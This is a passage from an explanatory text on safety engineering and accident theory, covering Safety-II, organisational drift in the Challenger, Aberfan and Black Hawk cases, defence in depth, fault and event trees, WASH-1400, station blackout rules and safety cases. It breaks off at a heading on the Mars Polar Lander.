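Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, turned these ideas into a programme for managing safety. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out the programme for health care. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and managers look for the part or person that failed and remove the cause or add a barrier. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and managers try to understand how people usually succeed and help them keep doing so.

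If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, hardly anyone studies the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues think this neglect rests on two mistaken assumptions. One is that people can understand a hospital by examining its parts separately, as they might with a scanner. The other is that each part either works or fails, which may be true of a scanner but not of a nurse on a busy ward, who constantly adjusts what she does.

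Resilience engineers distinguish work as imagined, which is what managers and procedure writers believe happens, from work as done, which is what people actually do when time is short, information is missing and patients do not match the textbook. The gap between the two need not come from carelessness. A doctor who read and applied a guideline of fifty or more pages every time a patient came in with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Some public health systems have over 2,000 policies in force, and work would stop if staff had to consult them continuously.

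Staff take sensible shortcuts and nearly always get good results. Occasionally several of these adjustments combine badly and someone is harmed. Hollnagel and colleagues therefore argue that success and failure have the same source, and that investigators should find out how a task normally goes well before asking why it went badly. They want managers to observe everyday work in person, and to choose what to study by how often it happens rather than how severe it is. They also conclude that nobody can manage safety by constraining normal work, since the constraints would suppress useful adjustments along with harmful ones.

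They want to keep the older methods. They think most adverse events are simple enough for Safety-I and that the two approaches complement each other. But they expect the share of cases that Safety-I cannot handle to grow as hospitals become more complicated.

### Leveson's reply

Leveson edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she rejects Safety-II. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Her later paper goes through the contrast point by point.

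Leveson first objects that safety engineers do not wait for accidents. They identify hazards before anyone builds the system, try to design them out, and investigate the accidents that still happen. Hospitals, too, sterilise their instruments before anyone catches an infection. Engineers also do not see people mainly as a liability. They keep people in automated systems to deal with the unexpected, and Leveson notes that the US aviation regulator, citing safety, is resisting airlines' wish for single-pilot cockpits.

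She also finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A hospital that raises its profits by cutting staff has achieved something it wanted, but its patients may be less safe. Hollnagel and colleagues could answer that they count only acceptable outcomes as going right. But someone must first decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and that brings back the older definition of safety as freedom from certain losses.

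Leveson is right that prevention is nothing new, but Hollnagel and colleagues don't describe Safety-I as purely reactive, since it includes acting on risks identified in advance. She agrees with them that standard safety engineering has explained accidents as linear chains of failures, and that this no longer works well for complex systems. She also says that health care uses few formal methods of prevention. Safety-I may therefore describe hospitals, for which Hollnagel and colleagues were writing, better than it describes aviation.

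One of her own cases shows how close the two sides can be. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had always left the drug out in similar cases without harm, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it, and nobody had told the nurse. The doctor was confused about whose job it was, the usual handover did not mention the drug, and the electronic record did not show who was responsible. The hospital had three such events before investigators examined the whole system.

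Leveson says she cannot tell what Hollnagel means by the claim that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome. Yet the nurse did what she had always done, and a practice that had been harmless became dangerous when the surgery changed. Hollnagel's claim describes that case rather well. What it leaves out is the remedy, and here Leveson has more to offer: the hospital could assign the task to someone, change the handover and redesign the record. (The two also disagree about how much anyone can learn from success compared with failure.)

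A deeper disagreement is about constraints. Hollnagel and colleagues fear that restricting how people work will make them less able to cope. Leveson wants designers to restrict whatever can lead to a hazard and leave people free within those limits. Her example is hospital tubes, which may carry drugs, oxygen or food. If the connectors differ, nobody can join the wrong tubes, however tired or rushed they are. This constraint costs money, but it doesn't prevent any adjustment a nurse would want to make. Hollnagel's warning applies much better to a fifty-page guideline, which does prevent some useful adjustments.

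Both sides believe that people supply flexibility that designers cannot fully build in, that blaming people teaches little, and that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. Leveson adds that people can adapt only if the design lets them. They must be able to detect a hazardous state soon enough to act. The operators at Three Mile Island adapted to the conditions as they understood them, but they misunderstood those conditions partly because an indicator light showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position.

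## Gradual drift into danger

The nurse in Leveson's hospital case had always left out the same drug without harming anyone, until a new operation made the habit dangerous. Several researchers think large disasters usually develop in a similar way, through years of decisions that seemed sensible to the people making them. They look for the cause of accidents in a system's history, whereas Perrow looked for it in the system's structure.

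The British sociologist Barry Turner set out this view in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries into British accidents. He argued that a disaster has an incubation period, often lasting years, when events contradict people's beliefs about a hazard but nobody notices or understands them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises his explanation that people overlook early warnings because of shared beliefs about what is dangerous and how to avoid it.

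One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in 1966, killing 144 people, most of them children. Waste heaps in the area had slid before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But people in the coal industry associated danger with work underground, and the Board had no policy on the safety of its heaps.

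### Rasmussen's boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, proposed an explanation of how organisations are pushed towards disaster. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. An organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives people more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and loses control of the hazard if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to avoid overwork. Both tend to push work towards the third boundary.

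Rasmussen compares the small daily changes in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. No single change has to be reckless, because a steady push in one direction is enough. Suppose a team starts at a distance $m$ from the safety boundary and each change brings it closer by $d$ on average. It will reach the boundary after roughly

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

changes, however much the individual changes vary. Doubling the margin doubles the time but does not stop the movement. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thinks they work only for as long as someone keeps them up.

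The team cannot see exactly where the boundary is, partly because of defence in depth, the use of several successive safeguards. If someone skips one safeguard, the others still hold and nothing happens. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on what others have already done, perhaps in another department or company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) links neglected maintenance to the same process, which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls drift towards failure.

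Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries came aboard overloaded, and the company carried too many passengers. These all made the ship less stable. Operations managers were short of time and had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. Each decision saved time or money for the people who made it, but none of those people could see the combined effect.

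Rasmussen sees the same movement towards the boundary in court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Perrow also blames production pressure for Bhopal and Chernobyl. Rasmussen goes further and argues that if one mistake had not set off such an accident, another very likely would have later, but a court report on a single accident cannot establish that.

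### The O-ring record

The best-documented case of drift is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary backing up the primary. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings.

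The first warning came in a 1977 test, when a joint opened under pressure although the designers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol doubted that the gap mattered, and NASA kept the basic design. The shuttle began flying in 1981, and the damage soon followed:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
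| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches | Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
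| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The April 1985 erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the primary ring had sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that the failure also cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. Mulloy replied that investigators had explained the failure. A leak test at 100 pounds per square inch could miss a faulty ring because putty in the joint held back the air, but a test at 200 pounds would expose it.

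But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the field joints, where crews assembled the segments at the launch site, inspectors had found damage only once in the first nine flights. After the test pressure rose to 200 pounds, more than half the flights had damage there. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent as NASA raised the pressure in two steps. Both organisations knew the test could contribute to erosion, but accepted this to be sure the rings could seal.

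The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation departs from its safety norms, no disaster follows, and people come to treat the departure as acceptable. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA, Vaughan explains why the evidence did not alarm the engineers more. Some signals were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Other signals were weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The January 1985 damage fits this description, since Thiokol blamed it on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took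 it as a sign the boosters were behaving as expected.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers had already tested whether the rubber ring sprang back fast enough to stay in contact with the metal when a gap opened. At 100°F it did. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a telephone conference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

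Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware from both flights, replied that the damage after the cold launch was much worse, but he had no data to quantify the effect of temperature.

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers compared only the flights with damage, which were spread between 53 and 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

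$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10626} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. But this comparison would have helped Boisjoly far more than his photographs of soot did.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

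A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. Lund told the Rogers Commission that on this occasion he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He noticed the reversal only days later. It mattered because the evidence was thin, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose. (Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking.)

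### Structural secrecy and the question of blame

The Commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the recent history of the O-rings. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level.

Everyone at NASA knew about the problem, Vaughan writes, so she thinks individuals hiding bad news cannot explain why it lasted for years. She asks instead how people at NASA judged the risk. She uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it. Senior officials relied on the project's engineers for information, and NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests.

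In February 1985, for example, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far of the O-ring damage, which mentioned the effect of cold. The top-level review thirteen days later mentioned the damage only once, and called it acceptable because the exposure was brief and there was a backup. But NASA had formally stopped relying on that backup in December 1982.

"Everyone knew" is too strong, because the top officials had not heard of the launch constraint or its six consecutive waivers. Structural secrecy explains the lack of detail in the February 1985 briefing well, but it only partly explains Reinartz's silence on the eve of the launch, which was also his own choice.

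Vaughan's account is an alternative to what Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule after weighing the benefits against the risks. She expected to find misconduct at NASA, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, but concluded that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives, as Psych Safety summarises her book. NASA also stopped flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct, which is hard to explain if its managers cared only about the schedule.

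*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's harsher judgment that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's evidence counts against "knew" more than against "should have known", because people can sincerely believe something is safe and still be negligent in believing it. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failure could cost lives. That December Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had solved the problem.

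### Practical drift over Iraq

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, described a different kind of drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

Under the written rules, no allied aircraft could enter the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. But the Army helicopters regularly went in earlier because their missions required it. Their crews used a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong identification code for the zone. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft had got used to paying little attention to the helicopters. The fighter pilots still assumed that no friendly aircraft would be there before them.

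Snook called the process practical drift. Planners write rules for the rare occasions when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units work more independently, so each adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing goes wrong. When the units do have to work closely together, each assumes that the others are still following the original rules. In Perrow's terms, an operation that has been loosely coupled for years can become tightly coupled for a few minutes.

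At NASA, engineers kept reinterpreting damage they had seen. The danger in Iraq came from a mismatch between local habits, with no comparable damage to reinterpret. Each habit was reasonable, but nobody had compared them.

### How well the theory holds up

Cook's warning about hindsight also applies to drift. An investigator can pick the O-ring memos out of the files, but at the time every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts. Vaughan makes this part of her explanation. It does not fully excuse NASA, though, because the engineers already knew in 1985 that the erosion had exceeded the calculated maximum.

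Researchers also choose their cases because they ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the theory to AI laboratories, concede that their cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to failure. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations drift, and the only disasters occur at ten of those 800. Drift would precede every disaster, but only 1.25 percent of the drifting organisations would have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found processes of drift in every industry it covered. The review supports the claim that drift is common, but the more common drift is, the less it helps to predict which organisation will fail.

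Vaughan's best answer is that the pattern recurred at NASA. The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. NASA had treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter since the early flights. The investigation board found the same organisational causes as in the Challenger accident. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its conclusion is not an independent test of her theory. She acknowledges that researchers know little about organisations that began to drift and then recovered.

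Some departures from the rules are improvements, like the shortcuts that Hollnagel and colleagues described in hospitals, so not every broken rule is a sign of danger. Drift can also happen within the rules, as it largely did at NASA. Rasmussen recommends that people learn where the boundaries are and practise working near them, rather than that rules be enforced more strictly. He argues that this practice may be safer than a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

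### Recognising drift in advance

The O-ring record suggests some warning signs to look for before an accident. One is that engineers keep using an analysis after damage exceeds what it predicted. Others are that the limit on acceptable damage rises after each bad result, that managers repeatedly waive the same restriction, and that people who want to stop must prove that going ahead is dangerous.

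Detecting practical drift requires a different check. An inspector in Iraq could have asked the fighter pilots and helicopter crews separately when helicopters entered the no-fly zone, then compared their answers.

In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen asks designers to state the conditions that safe operation depends on, and calls for visible indicators of its boundaries. This works only if someone knows where the boundary lies. Nobody knew where it lay for the shuttle's O-rings in cold weather, so NASA would have had to stop and run more tests to find it.

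Vaughan recommends that sociologists or anthropologists observe an organisation from inside and report regularly. New observers would take over each year, before the previous ones came to share the organisation's assumptions. Managers would still have to listen, and NASA habitually disregarded outside experts. The observers would also need to know how often the same warning signs appear in organisations that never have a disaster. Otherwise, their reports could lead managers to stop a lot of safe work.

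## Barriers and risk calculation

Engineers had a method for preventing accidents long before sociologists studied drift, and most hazardous industries still rely on it. They identify the hazards, place several barriers between each hazard and the people it could hurt, and calculate which of the remaining risks are largest so they can address those first. The arguments for this method are stronger than a list of disasters suggests, although Perrow thought extra barriers would create new trouble, and the Challenger engineers kept trusting a calculation after the damage had exceeded the calculated amount.

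### Defence in depth

Defence in depth was originally a military term. Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) finds the idea in a 1957 US government report on reactor accidents, which required several lines of defence, so that after one failed, two more would have to fail before the public was in danger. The review also found that the NRC has never defined the term consistently in its own documents. The central idea, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth*, is to have several independent layers so that safety never depends on one alone, however robust it is.

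Drouin and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four reasonably reliable engines than with one, however much effort goes into perfecting that one. Suppose each engine fails on one voyage in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together on one voyage in 10,000. A single engine would have to fail a thousand times less often than each of these to match that. Mixing diesel engines with nuclear steam engines helps further, because bad diesel fuel cannot stop them all.

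A nuclear reactor has several kinds of protection. Metal cladding holds the fuel, the primary circuit encloses the cladding, and a containment building encloses the circuit. Emergency cooling is meant to stop the fuel from melting, and evacuation plans protect people if everything else fails. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted and both the cladding and the primary circuit leaked, but the containment building held and nobody was hurt. People usually describe the accident as a failure of safety engineering, but it is also a strong example of defence in depth.

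### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that Reason took about ten years to develop the model and that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall influenced it directly.

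Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and they usually weaken the defences only briefly. Latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years, come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. Some, such as understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely, while others, such as an alarm nobody trusts, leave a lasting hole in a defence.

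At Three Mile Island, cutting the flow from the injection pumps was an active failure. The light that showed the command sent to the valve and the emergency procedure that omitted the crucial fact about the leak were latent conditions that could have been found before the accident on 28 March 1979.

That difference matters for prevention because nobody can predict which nurse will connect the wrong tube or when, but anyone can see in advance that the connectors fit each other. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels at which defences can break down: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the wider organisation. An investigator who has found the unsafe act can work upwards through the other three.

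The model is more useful for finding weaknesses than for judging which ones matter. Reason says that latent conditions are inevitable and that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. An investigator can therefore find latent conditions after any accident. The model also shows the slices as separate, although one decision, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, can open holes in several of them at once. It also contains no numbers, and engineers need to know how often each barrier fails and what happens when it does to decide which hole to close first.

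### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers usually work this out with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, something that disrupts normal operation, and works forward. It branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works, and each path ends in an outcome. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a barrier failing, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

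Take an imaginary tank of toxic liquid. About once in 10 years, the inlet valve sticks open during filling. An alarm then sounds, and an operator should stop the flow by hand. If that fails, an automatic shut-off should close a different valve. Each of these barriers fails once in 100 demands. The event tree has three paths:

| Alarm and operator | Automatic shut-off | Outcome | Frequency per year |
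|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | No overflow | 0.099 |
| Fail | Works | Near miss | 0.00099 |
| Fail | Fails | Overflow | 0.00001 |

The last figure comes from multiplying along the path:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001.$$

That is one overflow in 100,000 years. Two mediocre barriers are enough that a single plant would almost certainly never have an overflow, even though many operators would see the initial fault during their careers. The table also implies 99 near misses for every overflow, so if the automatic shut-off operates more than about once in 1,000 years of tank operation, the company has reason to doubt its figures well before anything spills.

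A fault tree can show where one of those figures comes from. Suppose the automatic shut-off needs a level sensor, a relay and a valve, which fail on 4, 1 and 5 demands in 1,000. If any one of the three fails, the shut-off fails, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. When the probabilities are small, adding them gives a good approximation:

$$0.004 + 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.010.$$

If the tank had two sensors and either was enough, both would have to fail. The analyst would join them with an AND gate and multiply their failure probabilities, which gives $0.004^2 = 0.000016$. The shut-off would then fail about 6 times in 1,000 demands, down from 10. Adding a second valve instead would reduce the 10 failures to about 5, and adding a second relay would reduce them only to 9. The money should therefore go to the valve or the sensor.

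### What the answer assumes

The arithmetic in the tank example is trivial, but the answer of one overflow in 100,000 years depends on all of the following:

- The inlet valve will go on sticking once in 10 years on average, even as it ages.
- The figure of one failure in 100 demands is right for each barrier, and it describes a real emergency as well as a test.
- The barriers fail independently. When the operator has missed the alarm, the shut-off still fails only once in 100 times.
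- The stuck valve, and whatever made it stick, does not damage either barrier or make it less likely to work.
- Either barrier can prevent the overflow alone, and each one either works fully and in time or does not work at all.
- An overflow always follows when both barriers fail.
- Staff repair everything before the valve sticks again.
- The barriers stay in place as designed, and nobody disconnects or bypasses them.
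- Nothing else can make the tank overflow, including the barriers themselves.

If the last assumption is false, the figure may still be correct for this one path, but it understates how often the tank as a whole will overflow. The result depends most on the assumption of independence. If the two barriers always failed together, the estimate would be one overflow in 1,000 years, which is a hundred times as frequent.

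The figure of one overflow every 100,000 years is also an average. An overflow could still happen tomorrow, and a company with 100 such tanks should expect one every 1,000 years.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Applying this method to a whole reactor took engineers more than twenty years. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history, describes the failed attempts. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and calculating the chance of each. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic probabilities this way, partly because its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. It kept studying component failure rates in the hope of building a complete model, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded.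 In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, did not believe this estimate, since the lower figure meant that a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe.

In 1972 the Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (not the Jens Rasmussen who described the boundaries of safe work). In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock credits him with combining fault trees, more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. About 60 people worked on the project for three years. The resulting report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. It is usually known by its document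 number, WASH-1400.

A probabilistic risk assessment asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the frequency $f_i$ of each accident sequence by its consequences $c_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_i f_i c_i.$$

Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed somebody, which gives a risk of about 50,000 deaths a year. There had been no reactor disasters to count, so the team had to calculate their frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes and from estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff make mistakes.

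Rasmussen's team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees but found that these could not show how a reactor's safety systems affect one another during an accident. So they used event trees to lay out thousands of accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system in a sequence would fail. They combined the radioactive releases with weather records and census data to estimate the harm to the public. They studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors running, that meant about a one in 200 chance of a core melting each year.

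### An answer to Perrow's counting argument

In a plant with 1,000 parts, no designer can check all 41 billion combinations of four failures. Rasmussen's team instead worked backward from the loss, a large release of radioactive material. They knew where all the radioactive material in a plant was, that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and what physical conditions would melt it. They could therefore ignore nearly all combinations of faults, because those left the fuel covered with water.

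The classic position is strongest when analysts work backward from a possible accident, because they do not have to foresee everything. Even Perrow's tanker accident looks less mysterious this way. Someone following the oil forward from the damaged hull would probably not have thought of the engine room. But an analyst who started with an explosion in the engine room and asked where the vapour could have come from might well have found the shaft seal.

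The NRC study acknowledges that nobody can prove it included every important accident sequence, and argues only that a systematic search makes a serious omission unlikely. This argument is stronger for reactors than for systems whose losses are less well understood, because Rasmussen's team had the unusual advantage of being able to name the one physical event that had to happen before many people could be hurt.

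### Finding weak points and ranking repairs

The study was poorly received, largely because its summary compared the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteorite doing so. The historical account in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) concludes that the summary presented these very low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reached a similar verdict in 1978, but it also praised the study's methods and urged the NRC to use them more. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, but its use of the methods grew roughly as the panel had urged.

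Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment usually argue that building the trees exposes weak points, and that the results show which repairs are worth most even when the total is uncertain. The tank example shows why this is plausible. If all three component figures in the fault tree were three times too low, the shut-off would fail on 3 demands in 100 rather than 1, but the valve would still contribute most and the relay least. The ranking is less secure when the errors differ between components. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, nobody could say whether the valve or the sensor contributed more. Rasmussen's team argued that for events as rare as reactor accidents, a result is often useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

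WASH-1400 found a weak point whose importance was clear without precise numbers. At Surry, two check valves in a row separated the high-pressure primary circuit from low-pressure piping. If both failed, the piping would burst and coolant would escape outside the containment building, so a single sequence would bypass several layers of defence. The study's estimate of the probability that both valves would fail was uncertain by a factor of ten. But the NRC's *LWR Primary Coolant System Pressure Isolation Valves (Generic Letter 80-14)* (1980) pointed out that regular testing would greatly reduce the probability, whatever it was, and told plants with this arrangement to test or monitor the valves. In April 1981 the NRC ordered regular leak tests at 34 reactors.

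WASH-1400 also changed people's view of which accidents to worry about. It found that small leaks mattered more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a small leak at Three Mile Island destroyed the core after operators turned off the pumps they needed. Bartel notes that the study had not identified such a sequence, and that it had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer.

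### Station blackout

The best-documented improvement is in how plants prepare for station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside electricity supply and its own emergency generators. Without power, most of the pumps that cool the core stop. WASH-1400 identified blackout as an important route to a core melt, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988. The rule required plants to keep their emergency diesel generators highly reliable, to be able to withstand a blackout of a set length, and to have procedures and training for restoring power.

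The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* reports that only 11 of 78 plants surveyed had a formal programme for keeping their diesels reliable before the rule, and every plant had one afterwards. Diesels were less than 95 percent reliable on average at 11 of the 78 plants before the rule, compared with 3 of 102 plants afterwards. All plants could now cope with a blackout for four or eight hours. Some had bought extra generators, which is the main reason the rule cost the industry about four times what the NRC had predicted.

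The NRC estimated that the rule reduced the frequency of core damage from blackouts by about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ per reactor per year, slightly more than it had expected. For 100 reactors, that is one damaged core avoided in roughly 300 years. No one can confirm this figure by counting accidents, and it comes from the same kind of model that led to the rule. The diesel figures are more certain because they come from generators that engineers tried to start. When the NRC later modelled all 103 operating plants, it found a lower risk from blackouts than earlier studies had, partly because the diesels had improved.

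The danger was certainly real. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out the emergency power and three reactor cores melted.

### The safety case

After the risk has been calculated, someone must still decide whether the system is safe enough to run. British regulators ask the operator for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began in the nuclear industry. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament made most nuclear operators apply for a licence, and they came to justify the safety of their plants in writing to get and keep one.

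On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Its fire pumps could have started automatically, but the crew had set them to manual to protect divers working near the intakes. In his 1990 report on the disaster, Lord Cullen recommended that offshore operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

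A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is supposed to be true, for example that the toxic tank will overflow less than once in 10,000 years if staff fill it no more than once a day. The evidence includes test results, inspection records and the fault tree for the shut-off. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example that only the inlet can cause an overflow, that two barriers protect against this, and that they share no sensor, wiring or power supply. Setting out the argument lets a critic find any step that does not follow. Test reports on the alarm and the shut-off would not show that both ran off the same cable, even if the results were excellent.

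The safety case also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail. Under a safety case, their doubts would have counted against the launch until someone answered them.

### The Nimrod review

That advantage disappears if everyone involved already believes the answer. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft used for surveillance, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe that was part of the original design. A later modification had made the danger worse, and the refuelling equipment had added a new way for fuel to escape. In Reason's terms, these were latent conditions, and they had been present for decades.

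The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. When BAE Systems handed over its share of the work as finished, about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and another 30 percent were unclassified.

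According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they wrote the safety case to document a conclusion they had already reached. NASA had reasoned similarly about the O-rings, but the Nimrod's safety case repeated the very assumption it was supposed to test.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance. A new name is a weak remedy on its own, because a writer whose employer needs the system approved still has a reason to stop looking early. Much therefore depends on whether the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the case.

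## Accidents as failures of control

Fault trees and event trees mostly trace accidents to parts that fail. But accidents can also happen when every part meets its specification, which is probably how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. Leveson built her theory of accidents around such cases. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system, and accidents happen when the system's controls do not keep its behaviour within safe limits.

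### The Mars Polar Lander

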